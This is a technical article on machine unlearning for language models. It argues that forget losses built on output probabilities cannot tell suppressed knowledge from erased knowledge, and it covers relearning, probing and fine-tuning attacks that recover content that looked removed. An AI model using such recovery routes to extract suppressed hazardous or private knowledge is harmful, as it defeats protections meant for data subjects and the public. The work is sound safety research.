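# Why forget losses based on output probability cannot tell suppressed knowledge from erased knowledge

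## Background: making a language model forget by further training

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning concerned with removing something a model learned in training. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, this usually means more training. The developer picks out the texts whose content the model should lose, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training sets) until that content stops appearing in its answers. The content may then be gone from the parameters, or it may still be stored there and only be blocked from reaching the output.

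### How a language model scores a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

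Suppose a prompt asks for someone's street, and the right answer takes three tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36. If the first probability drops to 0.001 and the other two stay the same, the answer's probability falls to 0.0004, so the model will almost never produce it from the prompt alone. But if someone supplies the first token, the model will still produce the other two with the same probabilities as before.

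A language model processes tokens through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. For every token position, each layer passes the next a vector of numbers called the hidden state. The model converts only the last layer's hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Hidden states from earlier layers can therefore contain information that the final conversion never uses. To look for it, researchers train a probe, a small separate model, to predict something (such as the person's street) from the hidden states alone.

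### Why developers want content out

Nobody can look up a fact in a language model's parameters and delete it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast a model with a database, where each record has its own place. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, describe facts in a language model as entangled with one another and spread over shared parameters, so a change aimed at one can damage others. The clean remedy is to remove the relevant texts from the training data and train a new model from scratch. For a large model, that means repeating an enormously expensive training run, and thousands of people might each request a deletion.

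There are legal and safety reasons to make a model forget. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, though lawyers still dispute how far that right reaches into a trained model. Copyright holders have also sued AI developers. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, cites the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. Developers also worry about knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into computer systems.

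Further training is the cheap alternative. The developer names a forget set, the texts or question-answer pairs whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, the texts on which it should go on performing as before. The usual objective, as Ren and colleagues write it, adds up a loss for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Training then adjusts the parameters to make $\mathcal{L}$ small. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between forgetting and preserving performance elsewhere. The retain loss is typically either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a penalty for drifting from the original model's next-token probabilities. The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent (GA), which runs ordinary training in reverse to lower the log-probability of the forget texts. A popular refinement, negative preference optimization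 (NPO), lowers their probability relative to the original model and makes smaller updates as that probability falls. Both are output-likelihood losses, since they depend on the model only through its next-token probabilities.

### The retrained model as the standard

If unlearning succeeded completely, the model would look as though it had never been trained on the forget set. In principle, one could produce such a model by training from scratch, with the same procedure, on everything except the forget set. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", bases its definitions on this retrained model, which some papers call the oracle.

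Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data end in different parameters. The comparison therefore has to be between distributions over models. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $R$ the rest. Write $\Theta'$ for the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure and $\Theta_R$ for a model trained on $R$ alone. Unlearning is exact if, for every $D$ and every $F$ within it, the two have the same distribution:

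$$\mathrm{Law}(\Theta') = \mathrm{Law}(\Theta_R)$$

Large models rarely allow this. Approximate unlearning asks only that the two distributions lie within a tolerance $\tau$ of each other under some chosen distance:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathrm{Law}(\Theta'), \mathrm{Law}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

One common version comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any single record. It requires, for every set $S$ of possible models, that $\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$, and the same with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, no test on the finished model can do much better than chance at identifying which procedure produced it.

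Whether a model counts as having forgotten depends on the distance used to compare it with a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues allow the distance to compare either parameters or behaviour, meaning responses to some range of prompts. Ren and colleagues define the whole task through output distributions. Under a purely behavioural distance, a model could match the retrained one on every prompt in the comparison and still have the content it was meant to forget in its parameters. The reference model matters too. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) notes that comparing the changed model with the original measures how much it changed, while comparing it with retrained models shows whether it changed in the right way.

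Yoon and colleagues' main claim, which they draw from these definitions, is that deletion and suppression are different goals. Deletion starts from a precise list of texts, and success is measured against the retrained model. Most other requests to "forget" start from a policy. For example, someone who wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France must decide whether it should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France, because no training set determines the answer. Bogen and colleagues see the same problem with dangerous knowledge, because the formulas of toxic molecules can be worked out from a high school chemistry curriculum. Yoon and colleagues object to calling the result of such requests unlearning and then grading it by whether the model avoids the subject, but not to the requests themselves.

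Their example of what such grading misses is a model trained, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. A developer could make it fail on exactly those problems, but it might still be better at mathematics in general than it would have been without that training. This improvement is also an effect of the forget set. A model retrained without the forget set would lack it, unless the remaining data taught the same skill, so a true deletion has to remove it too.

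Yoon and colleagues argue that retraining without the forget set remains the standard for checking a deletion, even if it is too expensive to do for a frontier model. They say researchers can instead use a declared stand-in, such as the last copy saved before the forget set entered training. If the forget set came in during fine-tuning (later training on a smaller dataset), researchers can rerun just that stage. A harder problem is that no method working from only the trained model and the forget set may be able to reproduce the retrained model. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) explains that two different datasets can produce the same trained model, yet retraining after removing the same forget set from each can produce very different models. The method receives the same inputs in both cases, so it has no way to determine which retrained model to match.

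### Suppression and erasure

Sorting methods by their goal doesn't help much with a finished model, because the developer's intentions can't be read from its parameters. Researchers also disagree about which goal a method has. Ren and colleagues list GA and NPO among methods meant to remove knowledge, while Yoon and colleagues list both as methods that suppress output likelihood. Defining suppression and erasure by what someone can recover from the model avoids this disagreement.

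Knowledge is suppressed if the model no longer outputs it but someone can recover it with less effort than it would take to teach it to the retrained model, which never trained on it. Knowledge is erased if recovering it takes at least as much effort as teaching it to the retrained model. Shankar and colleagues add a middle level, at which training has weakened the content inside the model without removing it. Under the definition here, that is still suppression as long as recovering the content takes less effort than teaching it.

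The direct way to test whether knowledge was suppressed or erased is to train the unlearned model briefly and measure how much of the forgotten content returns. Papers usually call this relearning. The retrained model must be given the same training for comparison, because a model trained on the forgotten facts will learn them whether or not it ever held them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) avoids part of this problem by training on harmless data that does not include the target content. Unlearned models tend to recover the content after such training, whereas a retrained model should not.

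Probes need the same control, since a flexible enough probe may work out an answer from general clues that the retrained model also contains. And the evidence is lopsided. A successful recovery establishes suppression, but a failed one establishes only that this attempt, with this much training, didn't work. (Erasure is also a weaker condition than exact unlearning. A model might lose the content for good and still differ from the retrained model in other ways, for instance by writing worse prose.)

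A model can stop outputting what it learned without having forgotten it. For example, the last layer of an image classifier turns internal features into a score for each class, and a developer can make the classifier "forget" a class by setting that class's weights in this layer to zero, which leaves the features unchanged. *FG-OrIU* (2026) includes this method as a baseline in a test that freezes the earlier layers and trains a new last layer on all the classes, and the lost ability returns easily. In the same test, earlier unlearning methods let 15 to 70 per cent of the original performance return. These percentages alone don't measure what those methods left behind, because general visual features help with any image, so a network that never saw the classes might also show some of this performance. This doubt doesn't apply to zeroing the weights, because that method never changes the features.

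The definition also fails in the other direction, because a model can produce content that it never took from the forget set. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, apparently because people had uploaded holiday photographs from Disney World. A retrained language model may likewise answer a "forgotten" question because the fact also appears in the retain set, or get it partly right by guessing. A model that refuses every question on the subject scores better on a test that checks only whether it withholds the answers, but it is less like the retrained model.

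### When suppression is enough

Suppression is often enough for a model that stays on the developer's servers and answers ordinary prompts. Yoon and colleagues agree when the goal is only to control outputs. The developer can also put filters around the model and fix leaks after discovering them. Shankar and colleagues caution that this protection works against people who ask in normal ways, but much less against someone who searches systematically for a prompt that gets past it.

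Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter is part of the service around a model, so if the developer releases the weights, a downloaded copy comes without it. Anyone with the copy can also read its hidden states and train it further, so they can run a recovery test whenever they like. Customer fine-tuning can also bring suppressed content back by accident, since a company may do so without knowing it when it trains the developer's model on its own harmless documents.

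The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, accepts in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It will treat a model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data from the model itself or obtain them through queries. Assessors should therefore consider direct access to the model as well as its answers. Suppression reduces only the risk from queries. The board counts techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data among the safeguards that can help a developer's case, but regulators may also order the erasure of a dataset or a whole model.

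German copyright law has moved the same way, at least for now. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court held memorised song lyrics inside a language model to be a reproduction in themselves. The law firm Hogan Lovells adds that the court considered it irrelevant that the model stores the lyrics as probability values. In July 2026 the same court ruled against the music generator Suno, and according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), its injunction covers reproduction within the model as a separate item. OpenAI's case is under appeal and Suno's can still be appealed, while the English High Court found no memorisation in the image model at issue in Getty Images v Stability AI. The Munich judges also inferred Suno's memorisation from the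 model's output, which leaves open how they would treat a model that contains a song but never outputs it. Still, these rulings are hard to reconcile with Shankar and colleagues' view that suppression is an adequate defence for copyrighted material.

The two surveys disagree about hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues think that suppressing outputs may be enough, while Shankar and colleagues require true forgetting. Ren and colleagues are probably considering an adversary who can only chat with the model, and Shankar and colleagues one who has its weights.

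A developer therefore needs to know whether a training run has suppressed the knowledge or erased it. The run reports the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which the usual methods compute from next-token probabilities on the forget and retain sets, without any probe or recovery test. The question is whether a developer can use this loss to tell suppression from erasure.

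## What the forget losses measure

A forget loss depends only on the quantities in its formula. In the common methods, these are the probabilities the model assigns to the answers in the forget set, to a refusal that should replace them, or to every token in the vocabulary.

### The losses in one notation

Write $p_\theta$ for the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $p_0$ for the original model, which stays fixed. Each forget example is a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ means the average over the forget set. Gradient ascent minimises the log-probability of the answer:

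$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_F\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Gradient difference, a common baseline, adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set $R$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}_F\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived NPO from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. A forget set supplies only answers to reject, so they dropped the preferred answer from the formula. Let $r = p_\theta(y \mid x) / p_0(y \mid x)$ be the answer's new probability divided by its original one. Then

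$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_F\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big]$$

The developer chooses the positive number $\beta$, which controls how quickly the loss levels off as $r$ falls. The NPO loss is never below 0, whereas GA's loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero.

*Simplicity Prevails* (2024) introduced SimNPO, which leaves out the original model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length:

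$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_F\big[\log\big(1 + e^{\gamma}\, p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/T}\big)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a margin, which developers often set to 0, according to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025). Papers usually write NPO and SimNPO with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the identity $-\log\sigma(-z) = \log(1+e^z)$ gives the forms used here. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as suppressing the generation of the target answers, and the formula has no term for anything else.

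A developer can also train the model towards a refusal $y'$, such as "I don't know". Plain refusal training is ordinary training on the forget prompts with the refusal as the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} = -\mathbb{E}_F\big[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]$$

DPO treats the refusal as the preferred answer and the forget answer as the rejected one. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give a version for unlearning. With $r'$ for the refusal's new probability divided by its original one, it becomes

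$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_F\big[\log\big(1 + (r/r')^\beta\big)\big]$$

Entropy maximisation, from *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), aims to make the model as uncertain as possible at every position of the forget answer. Let $P_t$ be the model's distribution over the $K$ tokens of the vocabulary at position $t$, and $U$ the distribution that gives each token $1/K$. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

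$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = \mathbb{E}_F\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, U)\Big] = \log K - \mathbb{E}_F\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_t)\Big]$$

The entropy $H$ is largest when all tokens are equally likely. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that this loss always lies between 0 and $\log K$ (about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens), which keeps training stable.

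In every one of these formulas, $\theta$ appears only inside a next-token probability. Someone with a printout of those probabilities could compute the losses without ever opening the model. (Some methods do compute a loss on hidden states, and they fall outside this family.)

### From an error at the output to a change in the weights

Training updates the parameters using the gradient of the loss, and the gradient depends on the network's internals. So the gradient could in principle carry information about where the model stores a fact, even though the loss doesn't.

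To see what it carries, start at the output. The token scores at position $t$ form a vector of logits, $z_t$, which the softmax function turns into probabilities:

$$P_t(j) = \frac{e^{z_t(j)}}{\sum_k e^{z_t(k)}}$$

Differentiating the log-probability of the target token $y_t$ with respect to the logits gives $e_{y_t} - P_t$, where $e_{y_t}$ is a vector with 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. This is the error at the output: 1 minus the predicted probability for the target, and 0 minus the predicted probability for every other token. The chain rule then passes it back through the network:

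$$g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t^\top\, (e_{y_t} - P_t), \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \theta}$$

The matrix $J_t$ records how much each logit would change if each parameter changed slightly.

Suppose a prompt asks for someone's street. The model gives the right answer, Maple, a probability of 0.7, and gives Oak 0.2, Elm 0.08 and Main 0.02. The error is +0.3 for Maple, −0.2 for Oak, −0.08 for Elm and −0.02 for Main. GA subtracts the gradient, so a step lowers Maple's score and raises the other three in proportion to their current probabilities.

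The other losses mostly rescale this same gradient. Differentiating them gives:

| Loss | Gradient for one forget example |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $g(y)$ |
| Gradient difference | $g(y)$, alongside ordinary training on retain examples |
| NPO | $\dfrac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\; g(y)$ |
| SimNPO | $\dfrac{2}{T}\cdot\dfrac{u}{1+u}\; g(y)$, with $u = e^{\gamma} p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/T}$ |
| Refusal training | $-g(y')$ |
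| DPO | $\dfrac{2s^\beta}{1+s^\beta}\,\big(g(y) - g(y')\big)$, with $s = r/r'$ |
| Entropy maximisation | $\dfrac{1}{T}\sum_t J_t^\top \epsilon_t$, with $\epsilon_t(j) = P_t(j)\,\big(\log P_t(j) + H(P_t)\big)$ |

NPO and SimNPO multiply GA's gradient by a number that depends on the answer's probability. SimNPO's number also depends on the answer's length, so long answers get a weaker push. Refusal training doesn't use the forget answer, whose probability falls only because the refusal takes up more of the total. Entropy maximisation has a different error, which depends on the direction of the divergence. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou et al., 2026) reverses the divergence to $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_t)$, which changes the error for token $j$ to $P_t(j) - 1/K$. Both versions have their minimum at the uniform distribution. But if the model is almost certain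 of a token, as it may be with memorised text, the original version's error is close to zero, while the reversed version's error for that token is close to 1.

In these gradients, only $J_t$ depends on the inside of the network. It measures how much each parameter influences the logits at the forget prompts. The forget loss doesn't update parameters that have no such influence, whatever they store. Among parameters that do, $J_t$ doesn't distinguish one that stores the street from one that carries it from storage to the output, because changing either will lower the probability of Maple.

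The updates can still affect layers far from the output. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared layers using the G-effect, the dot product of the forget loss's gradient with the gradient of the ordinary training loss on some chosen data. When it is strongly negative, an unlearning step makes the model much worse at predicting those data. The paper used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. With Llama-2-7B and the 5 per cent split, GA had a far larger effect in the early layers than in the middle and late ones.

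The exception was the last layer, which produces the logits. Its G-effect was also large, and it didn't settle near zero as training continued. Wang and colleagues suggest that the outputs of this layer were being rescaled in a way that kept lowering GA's loss, which has no lower bound. If so, some of the later fall in the loss came from a change that could have happened without changing anything stored in the earlier layers.

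### GA keeps pushing and NPO stops

The error of gradient ascent (GA) for the target token is 1 minus the token's probability. The error is 0.01 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.99, and it rises to 0.999 as the probability drops to 0.001. GA therefore pushes a memorised token's logit down weakly at first and most strongly after the model has stopped producing the token, and the push doesn't weaken as the probability falls further.

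Wang and colleagues describe the same behaviour through the identity $\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p} \nabla p$, and attribute GA's excessive unlearning to the factor $1/p$, which grows without limit as the token's probability falls. But $\nabla p$ shrinks along with $p$, so the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the token's logit levels off at 1. This bounded gradient can still move the parameters far from their original values. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simple two-class logistic model, that the distance from the original parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only logarithmically under NPO.

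The difference comes from NPO's weight, which follows from its loss in one step:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^\beta) = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

At the start $r = 1$ and the weight is 1, so the first NPO step is a GA step. Dang and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ by default. With that value, the weight is about 0.77 when the answer has become a hundred times less likely ($r = 10^{-2}$), 0.18 at $r = 10^{-10}$ and 0.002 at $r = 10^{-30}$. Ratios this small are easy to reach because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens. If each of 30 tokens becomes ten times less likely, $r$ is $10^{-30}$. With a larger $\beta$, the weight falls sooner. For example, at $\beta = 1$ it is about 0.02 when $r = 10^{-2}$. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the weight approaches 1 for any $r$, and NPO becomes GA.

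How soon NPO stops also depends on how the code defines the probability of an answer. Zare Zade and colleagues define it as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The same 30-token answer then has $r = 0.1$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is still 0.89. Two papers can therefore both report "NPO with $\beta = 0.1$" but use very different weights for the same answer.

NPO's weight falls whenever the whole answer becomes unlikely, even if only one token caused the drop. In the three-token address from the background section, only the first token became unlikely. With $\beta = 1$, NPO's weight would already be 0.002, and training would almost stop before the other two tokens became unlikely. Wang and colleagues found that computing the weight separately for each token increased forgetting and did less damage elsewhere.

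In their run on the 5 per cent split, NPO's average weight fell rapidly from 1 to 0. GA's G-effect on the forget set fell from about 0 to −350,000 within some 60 steps, and its G-effect on the data the model should have kept fell on a similar scale. On the same split, Zhang and colleagues saw the result in the GA model's answers, which soon became gibberish as the model lost all general usefulness. Its resemblance to the retrained model improved briefly and then disappeared. On the 1 per cent split, the GA model came closest to the retrained model at the sixth training step. A developer could stop there, but the best step to stop at varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

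Adding a retain loss doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. As the model fits the retain set, the errors there shrink, while GA's error on the forget set stays near 1. Wang and colleagues' comparison on the 5 per cent split, again with Llama-2-7B, included a KL penalty that held the model's predictions on retain data close to the original ones:

| Method | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set | General utility |
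|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GA | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Weighted GA | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Refusal training | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer someone has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. GA reduced it to zero on the forget set, but also to almost zero on the retain set. NPO was milder but still did some damage. Wang and colleagues' own repair, weighted GA, multiplies each token's log-probability by a power of that token's probability, so the update shrinks as the token becomes unlikely, much as in NPO. They describe this mechanism as a form of early stopping.

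After refusal training, the forget answers were slightly easier to extract than before. This fits the formula, which trains the model to begin with a refusal and has no term for what should follow the opening words of the true answer. Refusal training can also affect questions outside the forget set. In Zare Zade and colleagues' tests on the 5 per cent split, models with refusal training and a retain loss had a utility score of 0 (the score is a harmonic mean, so it is 0 if any component is 0). Zhang and colleagues also found that such models answered "I don't know" to commonsense questions.

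The evidence on SimNPO conflicts. *Unlearning That Lasts* found that models trained with SimNPO often drifted far from the original and lost much of their usefulness, even with a retain loss. It attributes this to the loss having no comparison with the original model. But on TOFU's 5 and 10 per cent splits, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found that SimNPO kept utility close to the original model's and forgot less than any other method they compared. The settings and the retain term probably matter more here than the forget loss.

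### Probability can move to a paraphrase

GA, NPO and SimNPO lower the probability of particular strings. Next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the target token loses moves to other tokens, and the error at the logits determines how much each one gains. In the street example, GA raised Oak's score ten times as much as Main's, because Oak was ten times as likely.

The effect gets stronger once the target has almost vanished. Suppose Maple is down to 0.001, with Oak at 0.67, Elm at 0.26 and Main at 0.069. If a GA step with a step size of 1 acted directly on the logits, Oak would rise to 0.76, while Elm would fall to 0.20 and Main to 0.043. Maple could give up at most 0.001, so nearly all of Oak's gain would come from Elm and Main. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Its analysis shows that the most likely alternative always gains,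 and gains more when the target is already less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect with only a softmax and a negative gradient, without a neural network, so it isn't specific to language models. NPO's weight makes the steps smaller but doesn't change their direction.

Squeezing does not harm forgetting when the runner-up is the wrong street. But an answer that fills a whole sentence has many close paraphrases, and a well-trained model is likely to rank them high. Li and colleagues give an example from Llama 3.2 1B after NPO on TOFU's 10 per cent split. The question is which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in. Before unlearning, the model replied that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, it replied "She mainly writes in English", although NPO had cut the probability of the reference answer from 0.98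 to 0.06 and the reply's score on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with that answer, from 1.00 to 0.20.

English is easy to guess, so this case alone is weak evidence. Li and colleagues' systematic comparison is better evidence because it includes the retrained model. They sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability into the top 20 per cent, middle 40 per cent and bottom 40 per cent. They used a second language model to score how close each answer was in meaning to the original answer. The most likely answers were the closest. The NPO model's answers scored only slightly below the top group, above the middle group and well above the retrained model's answers, so guessing can't explain all of the similarity.

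Under both GA and NPO, the most likely alternatives became more probable early in training. GA later made them improbable as it damaged the whole model. One GA-trained model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always". Under NPO the alternatives stayed probable, because the gentler updates that preserve the rest of the model also preserve the paraphrases.

A developer who checks unlearning with another likelihood score may still miss suppressed knowledge. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tested whether common scores rank unlearned models in the same order before and after attempts to bring out hidden content, such as probing and relearning. Extraction strength ranked the models most consistently. Perplexity, which is GA's loss on another scale, was less reliable under probing, and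 on data outside the forget set its values before and after probing were negatively correlated. They conclude that such scores can reflect a model's surface behaviour more than the knowledge it retains.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues also lower the probability of the paraphrases, which they find using the model's own confident predictions. One version replaces the target in GA's loss at each token position with a mixture of the correct token and the model's current top $k$ tokens, which also lowers the runner-up's probability. The other samples whole high-confidence answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. Both versions lowered the probabilities of the target and its likely neighbours together.

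The gains were modest. On the 10 per cent split with the 1B model, the whole-answer version scored 0.61 for forgetting and utility combined, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for the retrained model. Most of the gain over NPO was in utility. The method did better on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. It reduced accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 27 per cent, compared with 30 for NPO and 25 for guessing. It also kept 54 per cent accuracy on a general knowledge test, compared with 44 for NPO.

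Both versions lengthen the list of strings that should have low probability under the model, so the list covers more ways of saying that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in English. But the loss still depends only on probabilities, so two models that assign the same probabilities get the same loss even if only one still contains the fact.

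## Why two different models can get the same score

The argument that a forget loss can't tell suppression from erasure is short. Let $P_\theta$ be the list of all next-token probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives on the forget and retain sets. An output-likelihood loss, together with the usual retain loss, is a calculation on that list:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \ell(P_\theta)$$

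Suppose two parameter settings produce the same list of output probabilities, but one has erased the knowledge and the other only suppresses it. The loss is then the same for both, so a developer cannot use it to tell which one a training run has produced. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and it applies to GA, NPO and any future loss of this form.

The argument requires two models that give the same outputs but differ in how easily someone can recover the facts. Different parameters alone aren't enough. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, gives a new $\theta$ with identical outputs, but the swapped model still holds exactly the same facts.

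The two models should also agree on every prompt, not only those in the forget set, so that adding prompts to the set can't separate them. If they differed on a paraphrase, for example, a developer could add it to the forget set and the loss would separate them.

### A model with a hundred facts

Take 100 yes-or-no questions about invented people. Half of the answers are yes, in no particular pattern. A toy model keeps a table with one entry $s$ per question, +1 for yes and −1 for no. A gate $g$ passes the entry on to a hidden value $h = g s$. A readout weight $a$ and a blocker weight $b$ then turn $h$ into the logits of the two answers:

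$$z_{\text{yes}} = (a-b)\,h, \qquad z_{\text{no}} = -(a-b)\,h$$

After ordinary training, $g = 1$, $a = 3$ and $b = 0$. The right answer has a logit of 3 and the wrong one a logit of −3, so the right answer's probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(a-b)g}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6}} = 0.9975$$

All 100 questions belong to the forget set. Questions in the retain set use a separate table and separate weights, so changes to this part of the model don't affect the retain loss.

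There are at least four ways to make the model stop answering:

- Empty the table by setting every entry to 0.
- Cut the readout by setting $a = 0$.
- Add a blocker by setting $b = 3$, which cancels the readout weight.
- Close the gate by setting $g = 0$.

Each change makes both logits 0 on every question, so the right answer has a probability of 0.5. In all four models, the ordinary training loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$, GA's loss is $-0.693$, and NPO's loss with $\beta = 1$ is 0.813. The entropy maximisation loss is 0, its minimum. Its gradient is also zero there, so training with it will stop at whichever of the four models it reaches.

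Only the first change removes the answers. It leaves the model as it would be if it had never trained on these questions, because without that training the entries would not have been filled in. The other three changes leave the whole table in place.

### Retraining on five facts

A recovery test distinguishes the four models. Suppose someone trains each model on five of the 100 questions and their right answers, using one step of ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 1.

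With the readout cut, $h$ still equals $s$ on every question, so the gradient raises $a$ from 0 to 1 and lowers $b$ from 0 to −1, making $a - b$ equal 2. All 100 questions use these two weights, so the model again answers all of them. The same happens with the blocker, where $a$ rises to 4 and $b$ falls to 2. With the gate closed, the step raises $g$ from 0 to 3, which also reopens the path for every question.

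In the emptied model, $h$ is 0 on every question, so the gradient for $a$, $b$ and $g$ is zero. The step changes only the five table entries, moving each 0.6 in the right direction. The other 95 stay at 0 because the five questions contain no information about them.

| Change | Hidden value $h$ | Right answer before retraining | The five retrained facts | The other 95 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
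| Emptied table | 0 | 0.5 | 0.973 | 0.5 |
| Cut readout | $s$ | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Blocker | $s$ | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Closed gate | 0 | 0.5 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The last three are cases of suppression under the definition in the background section, because someone recovers 95 facts without teaching the model those facts. The recovery test works because the gradient of the ordinary loss differs between the four models, but the value of a forget loss does not include any gradient.

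The result depends on all the facts sharing one gate or one readout. Suppose every question had its own gate, and training closed all 100. Retraining on five questions would open five gates and leave 95 closed. Each of the five facts would return as fast as in the emptied model, reaching a probability of 0.973 after one step. No retraining test of this kind could distinguish this model from the emptied one, although all 100 answers could still be read from its table.

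### Where training ends up

So suppressing solutions exist, and they score as well as erasing ones. It doesn't follow that training must find them. In the toy model one can work out what GA does. Training on $N$ facts pushes the gate from all $N$ sides at once, while each table entry gets a push only from its own question. If the steps are small and $u$ is the size of an entry (1 at the start), then throughout training

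$$g^2 - N u^2 = 1 - N$$

When the gate reaches 0, the entries have therefore shrunk only to $u = \sqrt{1 - 1/N}$. For 100 facts that is 0.995, so the model has reached a probability of 0.5 with its table almost unchanged. For a single fact the equation gives $u = g$, so the entry shrinks to 0 along with the gate. Whether the loss suppresses knowledge or erases it here depends only on how many facts share the gate.

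A small trained network shows a less obvious influence. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used a network whose encoder compresses 16 features into four hidden numbers, from which an output layer reconstructs all 16. They trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, while still reporting the others. When they kept the encoder fixed, the output for B went nearly silent. To test whether it could still detect B, they measured how often an input with B got a higher output than an input without it. Chance is 0.5, and the silenced models scored 0.505. After the researchers put back a single number, the old bias of that output, the score rose to 0.815. (They took the bias from a saved copy of the earlier model, so an outsider couldn't necessarily do the same.)

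When the encoder could change too, restoring the bias had no effect, and the score was 0.501. B's contribution to the hidden numbers had shrunk from 0.2 to 0.0023. Samanta and colleagues attributed much of this shrinkage to training on the outputs that the network was meant to keep. In a separate run, they trained only those 15 outputs, with no loss on B's own output, and B's contribution still shrank to 0.0025. When they set B to zero in the inputs, its contribution stayed at exactly 0.2.

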